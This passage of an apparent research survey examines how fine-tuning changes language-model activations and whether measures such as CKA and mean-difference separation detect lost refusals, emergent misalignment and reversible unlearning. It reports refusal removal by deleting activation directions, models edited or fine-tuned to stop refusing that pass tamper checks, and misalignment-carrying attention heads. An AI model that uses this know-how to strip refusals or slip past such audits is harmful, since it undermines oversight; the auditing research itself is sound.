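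The slope can be positive even when the last layer changed less than the middle layers. Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, a contrastive objective that pulls two versions of the same sentence together and pushes different sentences apart. The slope was 0.42, but the Procrustes distance was between 0.98 and 1.18 from 25% to 90% depth and only 0.57 at the final layer. The slope was positive mainly because the earliest layer hardly changed.

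The choice of measure also alters the map. These are the values for OPT-125m after ordinary training on next-word prediction:

| Depth | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.075 | 0.278 |
| 1 − CKA | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.081 |

The final layer accounts for all the change measured by CKA, but for 56% of the total Procrustes distance over the seven depths. Billa argues that architecture determines how widely change spreads, citing CKA figures that put 98% to 100% of the change in the last layer for GPT-2 and OPT but 41% for BERT-base. Part of that difference may arise because CKA squares variances, if a few directions dominate OPT's middle layers.

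### The equal-step control

Later layers are closer to the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and tend to receive larger weight updates. Billa tested whether this alone explains the slope. After every training step, the equal-step control rescales each layer's update so that

‖ΔWₗ‖ / ‖Wₗ‖ = 0.001

The direction of the update stays the same. If unequal update sizes fully explained the slope, it should disappear. Billa applied the control to five models with four objectives each. The table shows the Procrustes slopes for each model's own pretraining objective and for SimCSE.

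| Model | Pretraining objective, standard | Pretraining objective, equal-step | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| OPT-125m | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.11 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The slope stayed clearly positive in 12 of the 20 combinations. Larger late updates therefore explain part of the usual pattern, and how much they explain depends on the model and the objective.

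At this size, the results also varied with the layout of each layer. In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, where the MLP takes the output of the attention heads as input, 10 of 12 slopes survived, compared with only 2 of 8 in Pythia and CodeGen, where the MLP and the attention heads take the same input. This pattern did not hold in larger models. With next-word prediction, the control lowered the slope of OPT-1.3B from 0.22 to 0.10 but raised that of Pythia-1.4B from 0.17 to 0.27.

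I would be cautious about reading much into either outcome. If the slope collapses, the control may have caused the collapse by forcing early layers to move. In OPT-125m with SimCSE, the Procrustes distance at 10% depth rose from 0.009 to 1.19. Billa attributes this to the rescaling amplifying noise, because early layers receive almost no gradient under this objective. A slope that survives is also ambiguous, because equal updates at every layer can still add up along the residual stream.

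Billa did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shape most chat models. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied instruction tuning in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* and saw a similar rise. In OLMo2-32B, CKA between the base and instruction-tuned models stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 for most of the network and passed 12 within the last five layers.

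They then trained LoRA adapters on the middle layers alone. For OLMo2-7B, this gave 37.5% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% when every layer had an adapter. Training only the top or bottom fifth of the layers did worse. So the layers that change most in ordinary training are not always the best to train, although we can't infer from this which layers produce an ordinarily trained model's behaviour.

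### Changed layers and important layers

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared where fine-tuning changed a model's internal representations with which parts of the model were causally important. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation.

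They measured change in attention with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' attention patterns, which is zero when each token divides its attention among earlier tokens exactly as before. They also tested layer-wise decoding, by passing each layer's activation straight to the model's output head and scoring the resulting answer, and computed CKA at every layer. Decoding improved mainly in the later layers, and CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the network. Changes in attention were spread more evenly across layers.

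To estimate importance, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. The method works as follows:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a normal input x, such as "a sometimes tedious film".
2. Run it on a corrupted input x′ in which a mask replaces the words that decide the answer, here "tedious".
3. For each edge, take the difference between the two runs in the activation a that the edge affects.
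4. Multiply that difference by the gradient of the task score L, which says how fast the score changes as a changes.

Averaged over inputs, the importance of an edge is

|E[∇ₐL · (a(x) − a(x′))]|

The method estimates the effect of every edge without a separate run for each. Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up their scores by layer. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where attention had changed most. They describe the correlation between change and importance as weak, but support this with plots of the two by layer rather than a coefficient.

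They also checked the ranking by direct intervention. Replacing the top 400 edges' contributions with those from the corrupted input cut performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The top edges matter more, but the damage from random edges is surprisingly large, given that they also report that the top 400 edges alone preserve about 90% of performance. The method may not separate important edges from the rest as cleanly as the ranking suggests.

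### Where edge attribution patching goes wrong

A gradient describes only small changes, but corrupting an input can change an activation greatly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the resulting error into a dominant term, which depends on the score's curvature, and a smaller remainder.

The estimate is worst where the gradient is near zero. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with an activation up to 1 and is flat after that, and the activation is 3 on the normal input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would lower the score by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes a remedy, which is to average the gradient along the path between the two inputs. The gradient is 1 for a third of the path and zero for the rest, so it averages ⅓, and multiplying that by the change in activation, 3, gives the correct effect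 of 1.

Edge attribution patching has a second problem that better gradients would not fix. It compares two inputs to one model, so it finds components that the fine-tuned model uses for the task, many of which the base model may have used already. Suppose one head contributed 5 points to the correct answer before fine-tuning and 5.1 after, while another went from 0 to 1. The first head ranks higher, but the second accounts for most of the improvement. A mismatch between change and importance is therefore less surprising than it sounds. Finding what fine-tuning did requires comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one.

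### Swapping parts between the two models

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same architecture, so researchers can move layers or activations from one to the other. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) did this with two versions of a 64-layer coding model that differed in how often their programs hit resource limits. Swapping the middle 32 layers reproduced the full difference in behaviour, and swapping eight of those reproduced about half. The weight differences were spread almost evenly over all 64 layers, so measuring them would have given little indication of which layers mattered for this behaviour.

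*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swapped only attention patterns between checkpoints. Patterns from the middle layers transferred 61% to 73% of the behavioural difference, while patterns from ten sets of layers outside the identified circuit transferred between −29% and 14%.

Late layers can also depend on what earlier ones have learned. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) tested this by pairing each model's early layers with each model's late layers, which gives four combinations. At the first word where the two models disagree, Zhou measured how strongly each combination favoured the fine-tuned model's choice. The table shows how much the fine-tuned late layers added to this preference, in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens.

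| Models | Added after the base model's early layers | Added after the fine-tuned early layers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 and its base, on mathematics | 3.43 | 3.28 |
| Five instruction-tuned models and their bases, average | 0.76 | 2.44 |

OpenMath2's late layers work almost as well on the base model's activations as on its own. The instruction-tuned models' late layers lose about two thirds of their effect when run on the base model's activations, so the change in those models is not in the late layers alone.

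Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers in formats such as JSON. One model in each pair was asked for the format in ordinary words, and the other was given a made-up code. Learning the codes made the late layers depend more on the early ones, by 5.6 logits for Qwen3-4B and 4.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Two models can therefore produce the same answers while computing them differently across their layers.

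Whether a change affects behaviour depends on the token as well as the layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 as they processed textbook summaries. Exchanging activations from layer 12 onward at the tokens after the summary transferred the difference in behaviour, but exchanging them at the summary's own tokens did not, at any of the 12 layers tested.

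Hybrid models can also behave unlike either of the models they combine. In one of that study's comparisons, inserting fine-tuned activations lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. An auditor who saw only the drop would overestimate the effect of fine-tuning.

### Removing directions from a layer

Within a layer, researchers often rank directions by how much of the displacement lies along them. To test whether this ranking predicts influence on refusal, Nakamura deleted the leading directions of the template-controlled difference from the chat model's activations in a band of middle layers. Nakamura then measured the share of 100 harmful requests that the model still refused.

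| Leading directions removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, random directions | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | – | 96% |
| 1 | 85% | 97% | 92% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% | 54% |
| 5 | 92% | 93% | 24% |
| 10 | 66% | 96% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 87% | 1% |
| 50 | 3% | 95% | 1% |

For Gemma-2-9B, removing the first direction alone nearly eliminated refusal. For Llama, directions that explained more variance did not always have a larger causal effect on refusal. Removing only the first direction lowered refusal to 84% in a separate test, but removing only the second left it at 99%. Removing only the third, fourth or fifth gave 94% each time, which is within chance variation for 100 prompts. Refusal was also higher when Nakamura removed five directions (92%) than when Nakamura removed three (80%), a larger difference than chance would usually produce.

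The random control is weaker than it looks. Twenty random directions out of 4,096 carry on average about 0.5% of an activation's squared length, while the leading directions probably carry far more. Removing the leading directions would therefore probably disturb the model more, even if they had nothing to do with refusal. Nakamura counted refusals by searching for 15 keywords, so incoherent answers without any of those words would count as compliance. The second direction on Llama is informative because it ranks high by variance, yet removing it had no visible effect.

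Deleting a direction also removes whatever the base model already represented there. To test only what fine-tuning changed, one would instead restore the base model's value along that direction. Nakamura describes this replacement as a possible attack on safety training, but all the reported tests use deletion.

### Attention heads in three misaligned models

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) restored base values in a study of a safety-relevant behaviour. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports recommendations. All three models also gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects.

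Subtracting each model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones gave a misalignment direction at layer 23. Copying one attention head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model then showed how far each head turned the base model's activation toward that direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for every model.

This overlap is unlikely to be luck. All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22, which contain 96 heads in total. If each model's five heads were drawn at random from those 96, the expected number common to all three models would be about 0.01.

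In the behavioural test, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the five heads' outputs with the base model's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the original set.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
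| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. Copying the three shared heads' outputs from one misaligned model into another also recovered, on average, 59% to 119% of those heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore seem to have a similar function in all three models.

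This is good evidence that these heads contribute to the misalignment, but weaker evidence for a circuit specific to it. The test used nine prompts and one base model. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a harmless medical model, and replacing the same five heads as in the misaligned medical model hardly changed the harmless model's preferences. They do not report which heads rank highest in the harmless model, so any fine-tune of Qwen might rely on the same ones. The results do not show that training altered these heads' own weights either, because a head's output also changes when its input does.

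### What an intervention has to add

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found the largest drop in CKA at the third-to-last layer of its model, and the profiles from three training seeds correlated at 0.99. The paper still calls the result correlational, because a consequence of the real change could be just as consistent across seeds.

Before calling a measured change important, an auditor should at least show that restoring the base model's value at that location reduces the behaviour. Inserting the fine-tuned value into the base model tests whether the change is enough by itself to produce the behaviour. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) found that the unmodified base model often displayed the fine-tuned model's conventions and dispositions when given that model's KV cache for the prompt. New capabilities mostly required the fine-tuned weights while the model was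 generating its response.

The control has to disturb the model by a similar amount. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which studies the effects of prompts rather than fine-tuning, replaces the activations of the five layers with the lowest CKA and, for comparison, those of the five with the highest. This directly tests whether the layers that changed most matter most, but replacing an activation that has moved a long way is also a larger intervention. Adding random vectors of the same length as the activation changes, at the same layers, would show how much of the effect comes from size alone.

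Comparing the effects of interventions at different layers can also mislead. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) replaced an emergently misaligned model's activations on the prompt tokens with those of the base model. Doing this at early layers reduced misalignment more than doing it at later ones. But an early replacement also changes the prompt's activations in every later layer, so it could have a larger effect even if the harmful change were spread evenly across layers.

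The test should measure the behaviour itself on prompts that were not used to choose the layer or head, and check that the answers remain coherent. A negative result can be misleading. Suppose fine-tuning created two heads, either of which is enough to produce a harmful answer. Restoring only one would change nothing, and testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Restoring both together would stop the behaviour, so an auditor should also test groups of changed components.

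## Have these measures caught altered safety behaviour?

Measures based on activations have flagged several models that answer harmful requests, but they have also missed models that answer nearly all such requests. False alarms are harder to assess because few studies include models that stayed safe after fine-tuning.

### How far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) compared activations with behaviour in 14 language models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Seven were ordinary chat models, two had only been pretrained, and five were public variants whose makers had removed or left out safety training.

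Messenger wrote 16 pairs of similar questions, such as how to hack into someone's bank account and how to set up one's own. For each model, subtracting the average activation on the harmless questions from the average on the harmful ones gives a direction. The separation is the distance between the two averages along this direction, divided by the typical spread within each group. Messenger took it from whichever layer between 40% and 80% depth gave the highest value, and treated anything above 3.5 as intact. Each model then received 20 harmful requests. Half of the models show the range of results:

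| Model | Separation | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, chat model | 4.66 | 5% |
| The same model, edited to stop refusing | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat model | 5.67 | 57% |
| The same model, edited to stop refusing | 3.33 | 93% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to stop refusing | 5.45 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretraining only | 0.69 | 75% |
| Mistral-7B, chat model | 1.39 | 95% |

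Across all 14 models, those with greater separation tended to answer fewer harmful requests. The correlation was −0.546 (p = 0.043), but the rank correlation was only −0.42 and not significant (p = 0.13). Most of the relationship comes from differences between groups of models. Among the six chat models above the threshold, the share of harmful requests answered ranged from 5% to 57%, and its correlation with separation was about 0.04. The measure can therefore pick out some models with no working safety training, but it doesn't rank the others by how often they answer harmful requests.

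Messenger chose the thresholds using the same 14 models, which makes them look better than they are. To correct for this, Messenger recalculated them from 13 models at a time and classified the one left out. Ten of the 14 models (71%) landed in the expected category. Two of the four errors were real misses, but in the other two the expected category was arguably wrong. The Mistral chat model was labelled as passing, but it had a low separation and answered 95% of the harmful requests. The edited Llama model fell into the lowest category instead of the middle one, which fits the 93% of harmful requests it answered.

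### Modified models that look intact

The two missed models were the edited Gemma model and the fine-tuned Llama model. Measuring at other layers didn't catch them either. From 20% to 90% of the way through the network, the fine-tuned Llama model's separation never fell below 4.0, and the edited Gemma model's values nearly matched the original's at every layer.

Messenger's second check compares the harmful-minus-harmless direction with that of the original model. A cosine below 0.8 or a change in separation of more than 20% counts as evidence of tampering. The edited Llama model failed, with a cosine of 0.55. Messenger also counts the edited Gemma model as caught, because its cosine fell to 0.70 in some middle layers. But at the layer the method selects, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so the model passes under the stated rule.

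Raising the pass mark for cosine similarity could cause false alarms. A cosine of 0.83 is a turn of about 34°. In Tsatsos's study, fine-tuning that was not aimed at safety turned the safe-to-unsafe direction by up to 35°, and probes trained before the fine-tuning still worked. A turn of this size is therefore weak evidence that someone has removed a model's refusals.

The measures failed more clearly on the fine-tuned Llama model. Messenger describes its direction as preserved, though without giving a cosine, and concludes that activations from the middle layers cannot reveal this kind of change. That conclusion is too broad, because the two checks measure only the distance between two averages and the angle of the line joining them, and a model's activations could change in many other ways. Nobody has reported the paired displacements, CKA or Wasserstein distance between this model and its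 original. The 97% figure also overstates the change in behaviour, since the original already answered 57% of the requests under the same scoring, which searched the start of each answer for refusal phrases.

Sixteen pairs of questions are too few for a precise measurement. Messenger resampled the pairs to get 95% intervals for the separation, using three sets of questions. The median interval was 3.4 wide, and 62% of the intervals included the threshold of 3.5. Messenger recommends relying on the lower end of each interval. On the harmful questions, this would flag both missed models, but also four of the six chat models that had passed.

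Messenger argues that separation is low in pretrained-only models because a model never learns to represent harmful and harmless requests differently without safety training. If activations follow bell curves, a separation of 0.69 means that a random harmful question scores above a random harmless one 69% of the time. Yet *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that trained probes scored the harmful question higher over 90% of the time in such models. Unlike a difference between averages, a trained probe can avoid directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons. The pretrained models may therefore contain the distinction in a form that Messenger's measure detects poorly.

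### CKA on harmful and harmless prompts

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nothing in the training data is harmful. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. They then gave each model 300 harmful requests. The 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20.3% of them, up from 10.0% before fine-tuning, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

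To find the layers involved, they computed CKA between the original and fine-tuned models twice, once on the harmful requests and once on 300 harmless instructions. Their ratio is

(1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio of 2 means that CKA fell twice as far below 1 on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. Dividing by the change on harmless prompts is meant to account for the general effects of fine-tuning, much as Nakamura's difference-in-differences does by subtraction.

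| Model and layer (counting from 0) | CKA, harmful | CKA, harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 3B, layer 14 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 0.87 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 24 | 0.737 | 0.623 | 0.70 |
| 7B, layer 27 (last) | 0.674 | 0.576 | 0.77 |

Plain CKA was lowest in the last layer on both kinds of prompt, so it would have pointed to that layer. The ratio peaked earlier, in layers 20 to 26 of the smaller model and 15 to 19 of the larger one. In the larger model's last seven layers, the representations of harmless prompts changed more than those of harmful ones.

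The ratio is informative only where CKA has fallen appreciably below 1 on both sets. At layer 6 of the smaller model, it was nearly as high as at the peak, but only because both numbers being divided were tiny (0.024 and 0.011). Adding 0.02 to each would cut the ratio from 2.2 to 1.4, while the same addition at layer 23 would only reduce it from 2.3 to 2.0. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the early values as noise. They didn't resample the prompts to confirm this, and the ratio was above 1 in ten early layers in a row, so the early values may reflect a real but very small difference.

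A high ratio could also arise because the harmful prompts are more alike than the harmless ones. Suppose fine-tuning adds random movement with a variance of 0.1 in every direction to all activations. If the original activations have a variance of 1 in each direction on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones, CKA will be 0.91 on the harmful prompts and 0.95 on the harmless ones. The ratio is then 1.9, even though fine-tuning moved both sets of activations by the same amount. Computing the ratio for two harmless sets, one more varied than the other, would show how large this effect is in practice.

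### Did the ratio find the right layers?

Zhu and colleagues tested the ratio by repeating the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement along a direction that separates refusing from complying. They applied the penalty only at chosen layers:

| Model | Layers with the penalty | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 25.3% |
| 7B | 15–19 (the peak) | 11.3% |
| 7B | 15–23 | 19.3% |
| 3B | None | 20.3% |
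| 3B | 20–26 (the peak) | 18.7% |
| 3B | 20–21 | 14.3% |
| 3B | 19–32 | 10.0% |

The larger model's results support using the ratio to choose which layers to penalise. Penalising the peak layers restored the original level of safety, but adding four more layers, three of them with ratios below 1, undid much of the gain. In the smaller model, penalising the peak layers barely helped. Movement along the direction continued in later layers, and only penalising a range twice as wide brought the rate of harmful answers back to 10.0%. Penalising two layers reduced harmful answers more than penalising the seven peak layers, though it also lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice safety test from 58% to 46%. The ratio gave a useful first guess at where to intervene, but choosing the layers still required a search.

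Probes gave less direct support. After fine-tuning, linear probes still separated harmful from harmless requests with about 98% accuracy. Other probes used the last token of a harmful request to predict whether the model would fulfil it. On the original models, these did slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome, but on the fine-tuned models they did no better than such guessing. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still recognised harm but no longer acted on it.

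The decision may form later in the fine-tuned models, after the last token of the request. The smaller model wrote out its reasoning before answering on 46% of the requests and the larger one on 60%, which the original models never did. About 40% of those answers were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of the rest. A probe at the last token of the request reads activations from before this reasoning, so it could fail even if later activations contained a clear decision.

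The movement of activations on individual prompts is also hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.28 between displacement along their direction and the change in an answer's harmfulness score. They conclude that activations moved furthest from refusal on the prompts where safety declined most. But they count movement away from refusal as negative, so the positive correlations support this conclusion only if the change is the original model's score minus the fine-tuned model's. They don't say which score they subtracted from which.

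This is still the best evidence so far for using CKA on a fine-tuned model. The study compares harmful with harmless prompts in models whose behaviour changed, and an intervention partly confirmed the layers that CKA selected. CKA would miss a shift shared by all harmful prompts, because it centres each set of prompts separately. False alarms are also untested. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model, a Ministral model and two copies of Qwen2.5-14B on the same kind of data, and none of these became more harmful. But they reported ratios only for the two models that became more harmful, so the same peak might appear in fine-tunes that stay safe.

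### High CKA after a large change in behaviour

In one vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, CKA barely changed although refusals changed greatly. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, used machine unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour. They trained three models to refuse harmful requests in text and tested whether the models also refused them in images. They then trained on images and tested on text, giving six combinations of model and training.

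After text training, the share of harmful image requests that LLaVA-1.5 didn't refuse fell from 86% to 1%, but CKA between the original and retrained models on harmful images was 0.95. In the other five combinations, refusals tended to transfer better to the untrained kind of input when CKA on that input was lower. Balaji and colleagues base this pattern on plots and give no correlation coefficient, so it is suggestive at best.

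The result also depends on the method used to count harmful answers. The fall from 86% to 1% comes from counting every reply without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, including nonsense. With an automatic safety classifier, which looks for harmful content, the rate fell from 34% to 0.4%. For IDEFICS, another of the models, the classifier found harmful content in only 0.3% of replies to images before unlearning, so by that measure there was almost nothing to remove. Neither method was very accurate when compared with human judgements of 175 replies. About 31% of the replies that phrase matching flagged were not unsafe, and the classifier missed 49% of the unsafe ones.

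Balaji and colleagues infer that LLaVA's refusals spread from text to images through a shared decision boundary near the output, with little change in the image representations. CKA can't establish this because they computed it only on harmful images, and centring removes any shift those images share. The distance between the average activations before and after training would distinguish such a shift from a change confined to the output.

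Some of the suppressed behaviour returned when Balaji and colleagues presented harmful requests in a wider range of image styles. Whether CKA predicted how much returned depended on how the replies were scored. LLaVA had the highest CKA on images after text training, which would suggest that its refusals were the shallowest. By phrase matching, LLaVA failed to refuse 69% of these requests, the most of the three models. But the safety classifier flagged 16% of LLaVA's replies, the fewest, compared with 39% for IDEFICS.

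### CKA and forgetting that training can undo

Better evidence that a high CKA can indicate a reversible change comes from Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They made the language model Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive rounds, then briefly trained it again on the forgotten material. The original model's accuracy on this material was 78.9%. Three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights, led to very different outcomes:

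| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | Shift in average activation after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133 |

The last column shows movement in the plane of the original model's two largest principal components, averaged over layers. CKA stayed close to 1 where the model later recovered and low where it didn't.

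In the first two rows, CKA therefore failed to detect a severe loss of performance, including on material the model should have kept. But it correctly indicated that the loss was temporary. Accuracy alone would have suggested that all three models were ruined. If the same pattern holds for dangerous abilities, an auditor who finds a high CKA after unlearning should suspect that the ability could come back. This is an extrapolation, because Xu and colleagues studied abstracts, code and mathematics.

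The comparison is also easy because the highest learning rate was six to ten times the others. Almost any measure of total change, including the size of the change in weights, would probably have singled out that model. Similar shifts can also be followed by different amounts of recovery. With a more selective unlearning method, the shift was 11.8, almost the same as in the second row, but retraining raised accuracy only from 37.8% to 46.9%. That retraining used other material instead of the forgotten texts, which may explain the weaker recovery. Whether a change is reversible depends on the retraining data as well as on how far the activations have moved.

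### Large internal changes with steady refusal rates

A measure can also detect a large change while refusals stay the same. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) found this in three of the four models they fine-tuned.

Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points, such as a model's activations. It joins every pair of activations that lie closer together than some distance, then gradually raises that distance. As it does, separate clusters merge, and rings of joined points form and later fill in. The method records the distances at which each cluster or ring appears and disappears. These records depend only on distances between activations, so, like CKA scores, they don't change when the activations are shifted, rotated or reflected.

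Malhotra and colleagues trained each model with LoRA on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. At successive checkpoints, they recorded the last-token activations for 250 prompts of each kind and applied two distances to the resulting shapes:

- The Wasserstein distance compares the rings at one checkpoint with those at the next. Each ring is a point whose coordinates are the distances at which it appears and disappears. If a ring that lasted from 4 to 7 now lasts from 5 to 7, matching the two costs 1. A ring with no partner is matched to one of zero length.
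- The energy distance compares the training objectives. It works on lists of 41 numbers that summarise each shape, such as how many rings there are and how long they last.

Neither distance compares activations directly, so the results give no direct test of the Wasserstein distance and MMD from earlier sections.

Most of the change in shape came early in training. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and objective, more of it fell in the first third of the checkpoints than chance would predict. The three models that started with only pretraining refused about 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout. The fourth, the chat model Phi-3-mini, came to refuse between 8% and 40%, depending on the objective.

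An auditor who took the change in shape as a sign of altered refusals would have been wrong about three of the four models. But those three rarely refused anything to begin with, and the test used only 60 prompts. Their behaviour did change in another way, because their next-word probabilities shifted during the same early period. The change in shape peaked at most five training steps before the change in those probabilities.

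The evidence that different objectives produce different shapes is weaker. Malhotra and colleagues ran each objective only once per model over the full training period, so differences between objectives could reflect ordinary variation between runs. When they repeated the early part of training with three random seeds on three of the models, the objectives were statistically indistinguishable (p-values of 0.92 to 0.998).

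The ring measure and three simpler ones all detected the early burst of change. The simpler measures were movement of the average activation, total variance and the average distance between activations. In Gemma-3-1B, movement of the average and total variance had returned to their floor by about step 35, while the ring measure stayed higher. It evidently detects changes that cancel out in an average. The root-mean-square paired displacement would also detect many of these changes and is much easier to compute, but it was not included in the comparison.

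### A direction for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broadly harmful behaviour, is a different kind of test for these measures. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Syed then asked them 115 questions unrelated to programming and counted the replies that contained code. Such replies are a known side effect of this training, but they aren't necessarily harmful, so the count is only a proxy for misalignment.

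For each model, Syed subtracted the base model's average last-layer activation on these questions from the fine-tuned model's. A threshold along the resulting direction separated the two models' activations with 99.6% accuracy.

| Model | Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Replies with code after fine-tuning | Replies with code after subtracting the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95.5 | 70 | 32 |
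| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.6 | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 614.4 | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 24.0 | 55 | 17 |

The base models each gave four replies with code. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models removed between 21 and 51 of their replies with code. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, subtracting random directions of the same length had almost no effect, so the direction clearly contributes to the behaviour. In Gemma, the result depended on which random direction Syed used. Adding the direction to the base models increased replies with code only in Qwen, from 4 to 14, so adding it is not enough to reproduce the behaviour.

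The high accuracy is less impressive as evidence of altered safety behaviour, because harmless training can also make two models easy to tell apart. The size of the gap also didn't predict how often a model replied with code, since Gemma had by far the largest gap and the fewest such replies.

As a control, Syed trained another copy of Qwen on secure code with the same settings. The threshold then did no better than chance, with 50.0% accuracy and a gap of exactly 0.0. This could mean that the direction reflects the insecure code and not fine-tuning in general, or that the measurement accidentally left out the newly trained weights. An exact zero is surprising because even harmless training should move activations slightly, and Gao and colleagues could detect 42 steps of ordinary training on code from a model's text alone. The control needs repeating before anyone relies on the direction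 to separate harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones.

Applying a direction from one model family to another worked less well. Syed used linear maps to convert directions between models. Six of the twelve conversions reduced replies with code by 13 to 46, but random or perpendicular directions of the same length had similar effects. These reductions therefore don't show that the two models represent the misalignment in the same way.

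### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared CKA, MMD and a Wasserstein distance on fine-tuned models with known changes in safety behaviour. Malhotra and colleagues come closest, but they didn't use CKA, and they applied optimal transport to summaries of shape. Chen and colleagues judged their distances by performance in mathematics, and Ding and colleagues judged theirs by accuracy on language tests, so neither comparison shows which measure would best detect a loss of refusals.

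Many of the models needed for a first comparison already exist. Zhu and colleagues produced six fine-tunes on similar reasoning data, two of which became more harmful. Running every measure on all six, with the same harmful and harmless prompts, would show whether any measure ranks those two above the other four. There are 15 ways to pick two models out of six, so even a perfect ranking would have a p-value of 1/15, about 0.07. A convincing test would need more fine-tunes, especially ones that stayed safe.

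## What can activation differences show that a single distance cannot?

Suppose one fine-tune shifts a model's activations by 3 units towards the topic of cats, and another shifts them by 3 units towards risky investments. The Wasserstein distance from the base model is 3 in both cases, but the paired displacements point in different directions. Researchers use several methods to try to describe those directions in words.

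### Reading the average displacement

The simplest of these methods is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It treats the training data as unknown and uses random web text:

1. Run 10,000 texts through both models and record the middle-layer activations of the first five tokens.
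2. Average the paired displacements at each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average into tokens. The main tool, Patchscope, gives the model a prompt that repeats words in the pattern "word → word", inserts a scaled copy of the average displacement at the last token, and records which tokens the model predicts next.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a scaled copy of the average displacement at every token while it answers unrelated requests, such as one for a joke.

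Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One was a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its top ten Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

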